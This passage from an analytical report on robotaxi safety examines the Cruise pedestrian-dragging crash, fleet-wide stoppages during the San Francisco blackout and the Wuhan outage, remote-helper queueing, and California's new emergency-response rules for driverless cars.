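| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
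| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath | up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. But pedestrians cross against the signal every day, and as Koopman points out, California's vehicle code already required drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect them. If the robotaxi had been going slower, it would have been further back when she fell.

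Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. The automated driving system (ADS) compared each predicted path with its own route but did not consider what would happen if the two paths met. Cruise staff later used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the system could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. The phrase fairly describes her route over the Nissan's roof, but not a driver failing to stop for someone standing in the road. In a recall the year before, Cruise (2022) had already reported that its software might not correctly predict a speeding driver who suddenly changed path from the wrong lane. A rule to slow down whenever someone is stranded in the next lane would have applied here even if nobody had foreseen how the crash would unfold.

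Koopman and Exponent differ on how much an earlier reaction would have helped. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. But it also calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before contact, which was two seconds after the Nissan struck. The explanation may be in the blacked-out pages, but on the published figures Koopman has the better case. Exponent's comparison with a human driver is more convincing. It allows two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least another 1.1 seconds to stop. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds and would have had 2.9.

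A human driver would probably have hit her too. But the robotaxi drove on within seven seconds of stopping, and Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's designers had foreseen that a robotaxi might hit a person head-on. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put after such a collision, but it could pull over after a less severe one, such as a side impact. The software determined where an impact had occurred from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. Because the pedestrian was lying so close to the bumper, the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, and the software recorded a side impact.

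The designers could have foreseen this misreading by studying their own car. A car's sensors have poor coverage just in front of its bumper, where a person it has hit is likely to be. The system therefore depended on tracking data when those data were least reliable. A rule to treat any impact of uncertain location as the most serious kind would have kept the car still, provided the software detected the uncertainty.

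The pull-over was also pointless, because the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to take it. Its map had mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for a better place to stop. Map errors are common enough that a company has to expect them. The general precaution would be never to move a car after a crash on the basis of its map alone.

The car stopped because of what it registered as a fault in itself, not because it had detected a person. The woman's body resisted the movement, and one wheel turned out of step with the others. Her legs were visible to the car's left-hand camera throughout, but the software never identified them. If the car had not registered a fault, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to the investigators.

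Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre were connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. They could see that it had hit a pedestrian, and they heard the bumps. Had the car waited for them, they could have decided what it did next. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian could have avoided the dragging entirely. I expect this rule to cover the most cases, because it works whether the cause is a bad map, a pedestrian's leg hidden from view or a hit-and-run driver.

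### The recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 copies of its driverless software. It described a defect that could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was, after colliding with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise changed the collision detection software so that a car in the same circumstances would stay stopped.

Cruise called the crash a "singular incident", but estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a large fleet driving 33 million miles a quarter would have between three such collisions a quarter and one every nine months. A collision that seems like a freak accident when a company is small can therefore happen regularly once its fleet grows. A manufacturer that plans to expand should judge foreseeability by the mileage it intends to reach.

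A rule that cars stay still after hitting a pedestrian would have caused little disruption. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians in the reports it analysed, and three of those collisions caused injuries. The rule would have held up traffic on those five occasions, plus an unknown number of times when a car hit something it could not tell from a person.

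Koopman suggests that Cruise might have designed its cars to move so quickly because the company had faced fierce criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had arranged in August 2023 for Cruise to halve its fleet after a series of incidents that included blocking emergency crews. Pulling over promptly was a sensible response to that complaint. There is no direct evidence that the criticism shaped this software, but a company can clearly make one bad outcome more likely while trying to prevent another.

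### A rounding error in Fremont

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash, so the crash falls under ISO 21448. An ordinary software bug caused a crash in Fremont, California, two years earlier. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) describes a test car whose software was checking the car's location. Computers store most fractions approximately, so two versions of the same position can differ slightly. The check wrongly treated such a difference as a sign that the car was in the wrong place and shut down the ADS.

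The car was moving at the time, and less than two and a half seconds later it hit a street sign on the median. According to the California State Assembly's account, it also hit the road divider. Nobody was hurt. At 25 mph, a car covers about 28 metres in two and a half seconds.

Hardly anyone would have predicted this rounding error, but driving software that shuts down while the car is moving is one of the first failures any designer should consider. The failure mitigation strategy exists to deal with it. A rule requiring the car to come to a controlled stop in its path, whatever has disabled the ADS, would have covered this case.

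Pony.ai corrected the faulty check the same evening and updated all three affected cars the next day. Its recall report describes a change to the code that misread the rounding error, but mentions no change to what the car does when its ADS shuts down for some other reason. Similarly, the update in Cruise's 2022 recall prevented one particular collision from recurring. Such repairs are necessary, but a different fault could still lead to the same outcome.

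### Five cases to try

A few imagined cases show how much a manufacturer can be expected to anticipate.

A robotaxi is waiting at the kerb for its passenger. A man drops his keys, and they slide under the car. He lies down and reaches for them just as the passenger closes the door. A manufacturer could easily foresee this, since people retrieve things from under parked cars and children play there. Repairing the collision detection software would not protect him, because there has been no collision. The manufacturer would need a way to check under the car before it sets off. A human driver might miss him too, but would probably hear him shout.

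A manufacturer can be expected to foresee a robotaxi breaking down on tram tracks, because the tracks are on the map and cars break down regularly. Most of the precautions are simple. The car should not enter the crossing until there is room on the far side, and if a fault still allows it to move, it should clear the rails before it stops. A broken axle will occasionally leave a car stuck on the rails anyway, so the company also needs a quick way to remove it.

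San Francisco is known to have earthquakes, although nobody can predict when one will strike or which streets it will block. Each consequence for a robotaxi is familiar on its own: no mobile network, dark traffic lights, rubble in the road and many more fire engines than usual. A manufacturer can therefore be expected to have decided what a car does when it needs help and the network is down.

Experts have already thought of streets flooding in a storm, which is on Kröger and Brettin's list. Flooding can defeat the usual precaution of stopping the car, which is supposed to put it in a stable condition. If the car stops in an underpass with rising water, the passenger is in more danger every minute. A rule to stop whenever there is water on the road would be right at the top of the ramp but could be deadly at the bottom. Cameras also have difficulty judging how deep the water is.

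A police officer may wave a robotaxi the wrong way down a one-way street to get it away from a shooting, even though its map forbids the move. Kröger and Brettin place "temporary external specifications", which would presumably include police orders, among the causes that designers do not expect or consider. Manufacturers should still foresee such orders in a city, because police there redirect traffic all the time. The difficulty is deciding whom the car should obey. If it ignores the officer, it may drive into gunfire, but if it follows anyone in a yellow jacket, a prankster can misdirect it. A remote employee can settle the question if one answers in time.

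### Rules that name outcomes

Manufacturers can rightly object that a list of such cases would never end. Thirty causes of failure can combine in 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, even before accounting for the street the car is on. The next serious crash might involve a case missing from whatever list a regulator wrote. That case would look obvious in hindsight, and the manufacturer would get the blame.

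A regulator can avoid much of this by listing outcomes instead of causes. It can forbid a car to move with a person underneath it, and forbid it to block a fire station or stay on tram tracks. A car can go wrong in far more ways than it can harm people. The manufacturer knows the car best, so it can work out which causes might lead to each outcome, and it cannot use the novelty of a cause as an excuse.

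California's reporting rules have moved some way in this direction. Companies used to report why a test car had left autonomous mode. The immobilisation reports required since April 2026 cover blocked emergency vehicles, stops on rail tracks and stops by several of a company's cars at once, according to the California State Assembly. The rules do not forbid these outcomes, but they do require the state and the company to agree on which outcomes matter.

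Outcome rules can conflict. If the Cruise crash had happened outside a fire station, the rule about people underneath would have required the car to stay, and the rule about fire stations would have required it to move. Someone has to rank such rules in advance. I would give priority to the person under the car, because moving could kill her within seconds, while the fire crew can see the obstruction and may be able to leave another way. Other conflicts are harder to decide, and a manufacturer should not have to settle them alone.

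Detection is a harder problem, because a ban on moving with someone underneath cannot work if the car's software has not detected the person. Cruise's designers would presumably have accepted such a ban, and their car would still have broken it. Programming a car to wait when its software reports low confidence does not always help either, because the software can report high confidence and be wrong. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026) from Avride, another developer of driverless cars, described a system that could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". NHTSA had opened an investigation that cited 21 incidents.

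The remedy is to base the rule on something the car can detect reliably. Cruise's software detected the collision and treated anything it hit other than a vehicle as a possible person. It got only the location of the impact wrong. A rule that said "after hitting anything other than a vehicle, stay still until a person has checked" would have worked that night, even though the car had lost track of the pedestrian.

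Such a rule again specifies a cause, so the regulator or the manufacturer still needs some foresight to write it. It also causes unnecessary stops, because a car that has hit a fallen branch will wait too. The wait lasts only a few seconds when remote staff answer as quickly as Cruise's did. After an earthquake, with branches everywhere and no network, cars could be stopped all over the city until somebody reached them. The rule would then need to let a firefighter at the scene look under the car and move it. A 2024 California law already provides for emergency officials to move a driverless car.

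A rule triggered by an impact does not protect a man reaching under the car for his keys. The manufacturer has to fit a sensor that covers that space, have a person check there before the car leaves, or accept a risk that it has now foreseen.

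## When a whole fleet stops at once

A rule that makes a car wait for a person works well as long as enough people are available. If several hundred cars need one at the same moment, most of them will stay stopped in the road until someone is free.

A common-cause failure is a single event or fault that disables many cars at once, or disables a system along with its backup. It can stop a whole fleet in a way that a city would tolerate from one car but not from many.

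### The same average, a much worse day

Suppose a company runs 800 robotaxis around the clock and each is stuck in the road 0.1% of the time. On average, 0.8 cars are stuck at any moment. If the cars fail independently, the chance that ten or more are stuck at a given moment is about one in 70 million. But the average would be the same if the cars never failed separately and all 800 stopped together for nearly nine hours once a year. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether a company's cars fail separately or all at once.

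Stops that happen together also last longer. Suppose a recovery crew needs 20 minutes to clear a car and the company has five crews. A hundred stops spread over several months block the road for a total of 2,000 minutes. If the same hundred happen at once, the crews clear five cars every 20 minutes, so the last cars are cleared after 6 hours and 40 minutes and the total rises to 21,000 minutes. Drivers may also be unable to detour around a stopped robotaxi because another is blocking the next street.

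A backup can fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. Suppose a car can use either of two mobile networks, each down 0.1% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, the car loses both for about half a minute a year. But the masts of both networks may draw power from the same grid. If a tenth of each network's outages come from power cuts that take down both, the car is out of contact for about 53 minutes a year, roughly a hundred times longer. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of outages, here a tenth, the beta factor. It is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare.

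Robotaxis in one fleet depend on many of the same things. They usually run the same software version and follow the same map, so one bug or mislabelled lane can mislead all of them. They exchange messages with the company's cloud service over a mobile network, and they obey traffic signals that need mains power. They also share a pool of human helpers, who are the backup for most of these other systems. A car that cannot interpret a dark signal or a wrong map requests help from a person, so anything that confuses many cars also overloads the helpers.

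### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The blackout began at 1:09 p.m. on the Saturday before Christmas, according to the electricity company's timeline in Smart Cities Dive. A fire had badly damaged a substation. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 homes and businesses had no power, nearly a third of the company's customers in the city.

Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in. The incident is described in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

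Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) said in its filing to the commission that the cars had no notable trouble with this for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., it began to call some of them back because its facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Cars stopped at junctions, some in the middle, with their hazard lights blinking, and other drivers swerved round them.

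An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets and came across a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28, and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

At 5:32 p.m., the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived in four minutes, but another unit was delayed by a Waymo car that completely blocked the avenue. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

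Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. because the cars were still on the street. Mayor Daniel Lurie sent Waymo's chief executive the locations of stuck cars in a series of texts, five of them within three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and the longest lasted 53 minutes.

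The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stuck Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true numbers were much higher, because its staff prioritized running the service over filling in reports. It also admits that the harm from the robotaxis is hard to separate from the harm from the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The ambulance and the two fires are better evidence than the totals, because in each case the records show that a particular car was in the way.

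### Cars or stoppages?

Accounts of the evening differ on what happened to the stalled cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. The California State Assembly wrote in its paper on the new regulations that the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot.

Waymo's filing largely resolves the conflict. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the blacked-out area at some point. Together they had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the state defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The figure of 1,500 therefore counts stoppages, so a car that got stuck at three junctions counts three times. The average was just under two per car.

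In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, which SFMTA puts at up to 64, somebody had to fetch the car. The Assembly's version is therefore correct for all but these stops.

Waymo at first withheld the number, claiming confidentiality at a hearing on 9 January (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It released the figure three weeks later in reply to written questions from the commission's judge. Waymo reasonably adds that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, and that some of the cars that staff retrieved had parked out of traffic.

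The count also omits how long each stop lasted, which matters more to an ambulance crew than the number of stops. At two minutes apiece, the stoppages add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo gives the commission more detailed reports but claims confidentiality for them, so the city cannot see whether a typical stop lasted three minutes or thirty.

Experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported. Waymo instead wrote that week, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but that a "concentrated spike" of requests had created a backlog and delayed the replies. The late start of the trouble fits either explanation, since batteries on mobile masts also run down after some hours. Calls to the hotline support Waymo's version. City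 dispatchers had working telephones and still could not reach anyone, so the company was clearly short of people that evening, whatever else went wrong.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported that some had stopped in fast lanes and others in the middle of elevated roads. In a video quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city in late 2024, according to a summary attached to Caixin Global's story, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stopped.

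One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Wang Zhen reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu's usual 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Nobody answered his calls to customer service, and after half an hour a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

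Getting help seems to have been a matter of luck. One passenger quoted by FintecDaily pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee, who cited a network fault and let him get out. 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of a Chinese news site, reported in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* that another passenger pressed the button several times, was cut off each time, and had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Police said nobody was hurt, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

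The only official finding on the cause is the police's preliminary one of a "system failure", a term that covers many possible faults. In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) stated more specifically that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this had triggered a programmed stop on the spot. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had also considered a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software. The recorded message and the employee's explanation also suggest a communication failure.

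Lu said that his car left the main carriageway once the emergency system had responded. If so, its steering, brakes and sensors were presumably working all along, which would fit a lost connection much better than a failed computer. But this is one passenger's recollection of one car. A city transport official promised on 2 April to publish the results of the investigation, and by September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

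The national pause in permits began a few weeks after the outage, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). In November, local officials in Wuhan were still describing road tests in one outer district as preparation for a phased return of commercial service, according to 潮涌AI's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

If the reported cause is right, the network fault mattered less than the cars' response to it. Mobile networks and cloud services fail from time to time, and a robotaxi can steer without either. The cars on the ring road could have continued to the next exit. Instead, about a hundred cars stopped and obstructed some of the city's busiest roads because they followed a precaution meant for a single car in trouble.

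### How a queue forms

Waymo has not published how often its cars requested help during the blackout or how long each answer took, but invented figures can show how a backlog arises. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blacked-out city, and each one stops after every 3 minutes of driving and needs a helper's attention for 30 seconds.

If no car had to wait for a helper, each car would spend 30 seconds of every 3½-minute cycle with one, which is a seventh of its time. With 800 cars, about 114 helpers would be busy at once.

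Now suppose there are only 40 helpers. Each deals with two cars a minute, so together they deal with 80 a minute and need 10 minutes to get through all 800. Each car therefore gets one answer every 10 minutes. In that time it drives for 3 minutes, spends half a minute with the helper and waits for the other 6½, so it stands still 70% of the time.

| Helpers | Average wait (minutes) | Time standing still | Cars moving at any moment |
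|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | almost none | 14% | 686 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 25% | 600 |
| 70 | 2.2 | 48% | 420 |
| 40 | 6.5 | 70% | 240 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 85% | 120 |

On an ordinary day, 40 helpers would look like far too many. If each car needed 30 seconds of help once every three hours, about two helpers would be busy on average. A lasting queue would form only if each car needed help more often than every nine and a half minutes. A manager who watched the team for a year could reasonably conclude that it was overstaffed, even though a surge in requests could leave most of the fleet stopped in one evening.

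Once the queue for helpers is full, adding cars does not increase the number that are moving. With 40 helpers and 800 cars, 240 cars are moving at any moment. The same helpers could serve 280 cars with hardly any queue, and 240 would still be moving. The other 520 cars obstruct the road without allowing the fleet to carry more passengers. A company should therefore withdraw most of its fleet as soon as requests start to climb. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after they did.

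The real situation was probably worse than such a calculation suggests. A stationary car blocks others and makes the junction more confusing for them, so they send more requests while it waits. Some requests also take much longer than 30 seconds, for instance when a passenger is frightened or a police officer is directing traffic.

### How many people answer

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. Only a separate response team in the United States may move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, so the worst cases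 depend on a smaller group.

The numbers came out because Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American companies in February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene. Without that frequency, it is hard to judge whether a company has enough helpers for its cars. One helper for 43 cars is plenty if each car needs help once a day, but far too few if each needs it every 3 minutes.

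State data have since filled part of this gap for Waymo. Its California cars made about 1,760 remote assistance stops a day in the third quarter of 2026, based on the quarterly total Hubbard analysed. If each stop took an agent 5 minutes, about six agents would be busy on average, so 70 should be plenty in normal conditions. During the San Francisco blackout, cars in the affected area alone had nearly that many stoppages in 11 hours, though the two counts may use different definitions.

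City supervisors questioned Waymo about this at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when the company would have more capacity, according to SFCTA. They confirmed the total of about 70 operators, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how many operators were available to San Francisco that evening, or whether the same surge would overwhelm them again.

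Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who had called the hearing, objected to relying on people in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo told Markey's office that the delay averages 250 milliseconds for its overseas agents and 150 for those in the United States. A tenth of a second can matter for remote driving, but it is trivial next to a wait of several minutes for an agent. An overseas centre has the advantage of being out of reach of a Californian earthquake, though it depends on longer cables. Mahmood also demanded that Waymo be able to call up a much larger workforce in an emergency, which addresses the more serious problem, a shortage of agents.

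### Is stopping the cautious choice?

Waymo defends its cars' behaviour as a precaution. A car that could not determine whether it could safely enter a junction waited for a person to check, and the company says it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution". An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily similarly said that the cars in Wuhan had probably stopped as a deliberate safety measure.

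Waiting for a check makes sense for one car on a normal day. Suppose crossing a dark junction causes 2 units of harm on average without a check and 1 unit with one, while standing there causes 0.5 units a minute. A 30-second check then causes 0.25 units of harm and prevents 1 unit. If the wait is longer than 2 minutes, it causes more harm than the check prevents. With the 40 helpers in the example above, the car waits 7 minutes, which causes 3.5 units of harm to prevent 1.

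Whether it is cautious for a car to wait depends on how many others are waiting. Each request takes half a minute of a helper's time, which delays every car behind it in the queue. Software that assesses only the risks at the car's own junction does not account for this delay.

The checks may also be less useful than they seem. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car wrong information, according to Markey's office. The case shows that a car can follow bad advice, though a single case is little evidence of how often remote agents are wrong.

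The defence is weak on a fast road, even for a single car. The cars on Wuhan's ring road stopped where other drivers did not expect them, and some drivers hit them. Passengers had to choose between staying in a car stopped in moving traffic and getting out into that traffic.

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, disagreed, telling Axios, "California loses power all the time". The staffing problem also predated the blackout, and a larger emergency was bound to make waits longer. On 8 June 2025, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company.

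The company has conceded much of this, saying that it set up the confirmation checks in its early days and is now adapting them to its current scale. That is a reasonable account of what went wrong. A precaution that suited a few dozen cars stayed in place while the fleet grew to hundreds, and apparently nobody had worked out what would happen if all the cars used it at once.

Waymo's decision not to cancel rides in the first hours of the blackout is easier to defend. The company told the supervisors that it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and leaving them on dark streets would have been a poor alternative. But it could have refused new rides while finishing those already under way.

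### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is for cars to request help less often. Waymo's product director told the hearing that the company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark junctions without requesting help (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the queue example, if each car requested help every 12 minutes instead of every 3, the fleet would need only 32 helpers, so the existing 40 would be enough.

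One drawback is that some cars will make a mistake that a person would have caught. Another is that the message about the blackout has to reach the cars over a network that may also be down. A car that has just passed three dark signals in a row could detect the power failure without that message.

Cars should also be able to manage without a connection, and a draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require this. According to 数智研究社, a car would have to rely on its own systems to respond sensibly when communication is unstable or remote help fails. It could meet the requirement by leaving the expressway and parking, without finishing the trip.

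This takes more engineering and testing. A company also cannot watch or recall a car it cannot reach, which is a reason to limit how far such a car may go. If several hundred cars look for parking at once in a crowded district, some will not find any.

Staggered updates protect against faults in new software. If a company installs a new version on 40 of its 800 cars and waits a week, a bug that freezes cars will stop 40 of them instead of 800. The drawback is that repairs also reach most of the fleet later, even when they fix something dangerous.

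Staggering software updates helps only with faults that show up quickly. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one behind its 2023 recall would recur at most once in 10 million miles. A trial on 5% of its 950 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would have taken about four years to cover that distance. Staggering also doesn't help in a power cut, because cars running the old and new versions face the same dark traffic signals. For cloud services, the equivalent precaution is to divide the fleet among separate servers, so that one failure strands only some of the cars.

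Hiring enough helpers for the worst day is simple but expensive. In the example, the company would need 114 people on shift but would normally use two. It could instead train office staff to answer simple requests during a surge, although they would be out of practice. For cars that need someone on the spot, participants at the hearing discussed paying for help from firms such as DoorDash, whose couriers are already on the streets.

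The remaining option is to limit the number of cars. Cummings and Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Such a condition could cap a fleet at the number of cars the company can look after in an emergency. With 40 helpers and the invented request rate, the cap would be 280 cars.

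A permanent cap at that level would force the company to keep 520 cars off the road all year just to prepare for a few bad evenings. Passengers would wait longer or travel with human drivers. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury in San Francisco than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, some of the people who switched would get hurt as a result.

A cap that changes with conditions would avoid most of that loss. The company could run all 800 cars on an ordinary Saturday and cut the number to 280 during a blackout. To do so, it would have to learn of the blackout within minutes and have somewhere to put 520 cars when its own depots may have no power.

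## Contingency plans with cities and emergency services

A contingency plan is what an operator and the public services arrange in advance for cars that fail or have to keep away from an area. For example, a company that has to take 520 cars off the road during a blackout needs to know beforehand where they will go. The nearest open space may be a school car park or a market square, and the company needs permission to use it.

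The contingency plan begins when the car has completed its own fallback and stopped. Somebody then has to tell the fire service that the street is blocked, answer when a fire crew calls, move the car, look after anyone inside and pay for all of this. If nobody has agreed who will fetch the car, it can block an ambulance for an hour even though its fallback worked as designed.

### The record from 2022 and 2023

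Early problems with driverless cars in San Francisco showed the importance of contingency plans with cities and emergency services. According to a January 2023 letter from the county transportation authority, quoted by the California State Assembly, even the shorter stops lasted through many traffic-light cycles. Some of the 9-1-1 calls behind the letter were about erratic driving. On streets with public transport, one stopped car could delay a busload of people.

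More incidents followed in August 2023, days after the state commission allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Robotaxis blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The collision sent a passenger to hospital, according to ABC7 San Francisco. Activists caused some of that year's stops by sabotaging cars with a traffic cone on the bonnet, which immobilised them.

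The letter's reports missed many stops because few people were about at night and many witnesses would not have thought to call 9-1-1. The fire department's records depend on an officer writing up the incident for a deputy chief, who then raises it with the company. Mariano Elias of the department told ABC7 San Francisco in July 2026 that it had 31 such documents, although it had been recording incidents for years. The city identified 42 incidents in one afternoon and evening of the December 2025 blackout. That figure includes blocked buses and trams that no fire crew would write up, but the gap still suggests that officers report only the more serious cases. A city can use these records to identify which streets need a plan, but not to estimate how many recovery crews to request.

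Elias also described fire engines meeting a Waymo car nose to nose. The car stops when it detects the siren, which may be sensible when the engine is behind it on a wide road. On a narrow street, the stopped car blocks the engine, and the crew needs a way to make the car reverse.

### What California requires

California's legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024 after San Francisco's public safety officials complained. The law's main duties took effect on 1 July 2026. Counsel Stack publishes the text of the statute, and the California DMV included the same duties in its April 2026 regulations, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

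The company must run a dedicated emergency telephone line, free to public agencies, whenever one of its cars is on a public road. Someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Meeting the limit need not cost much. City dispatchers' 31 calls took 156 minutes in total over about five hours, so on average about half a call was in progress at any moment. Three employees working only on the line could have answered nearly all of these calls immediately, although crews in the street may have been calling as well.

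Each car must also have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach remote staff, again within 30 seconds. San Francisco's firefighters can already scan a QR code on a Waymo car to report a problem, but Elias said this works only some of the time. The law firm Covington warns that federal law may override the voice device requirement, because the federal government regulates vehicle design.

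Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A firefighter who has to crawl under the bumper needs the car immobilised, while a crew stuck behind it needs it moved. Both the statute and the regulations join these abilities with "or", so a company could argue that one of them is enough. Neither sets a deadline for moving the car, so an employee who picks up after 20 seconds has met the time limit for answering even if the car then stays put for half an hour.

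Some cars have an override that lets a person on the spot move them. The company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. The rule doesn't mention ambulance crews. If a car has no override, emergency crews depend on remote staff or a tow truck to move it.

Officials can also keep cars away from an emergency by sending the company a geofencing message, which names an address, a junction or a set of coordinates. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message, for as long as the official specifies. A city has to set this up before an emergency, because the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, after the city first notifies it to provide the necessary information.

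The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), said that cars inside the area must exit and no others may enter, but the regulation requires the company only to issue the direction. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department changed its draft after commenters objected that the draft exceeded the statute. At 20 km/h, a car covers about 670 metres in two minutes, so it could reach a fire before the company had to issue the direction. The department says it may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate the area, so it may enforce the stricter version in practice.

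Each company must also publish a First Responder Interaction Plan and review it every year. The plan explains how to approach the car, check whether anyone is inside, disconnect its power and tow it. It also shows where rescuers may cut the bodywork to free a passenger. It is closer to an owner's manual than to a contingency plan, because it covers one car at a time and does not have to specify where several hundred should go in a blackout.

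The city receives a written notice of the roads, days and hours of operation and the name of a contact. The rules require the number of cars to be included before driverless testing, but not before commercial deployment. A fire chief could therefore have no official figure for a commercial fleet of a thousand taxis, despite having one for a test fleet of ten cars.

### Germany, Japan and Britain

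California's 30-second limit starts when an official calls, whereas the duty under Germany's Road Traffic Act starts when the car stops. Each car must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. If the car goes into a minimal risk condition (MRC), the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and begin whatever measures road safety requires. This helps when a car stops in an empty street at night and nobody has noticed. But "without delay" is harder to enforce than a limit in seconds.

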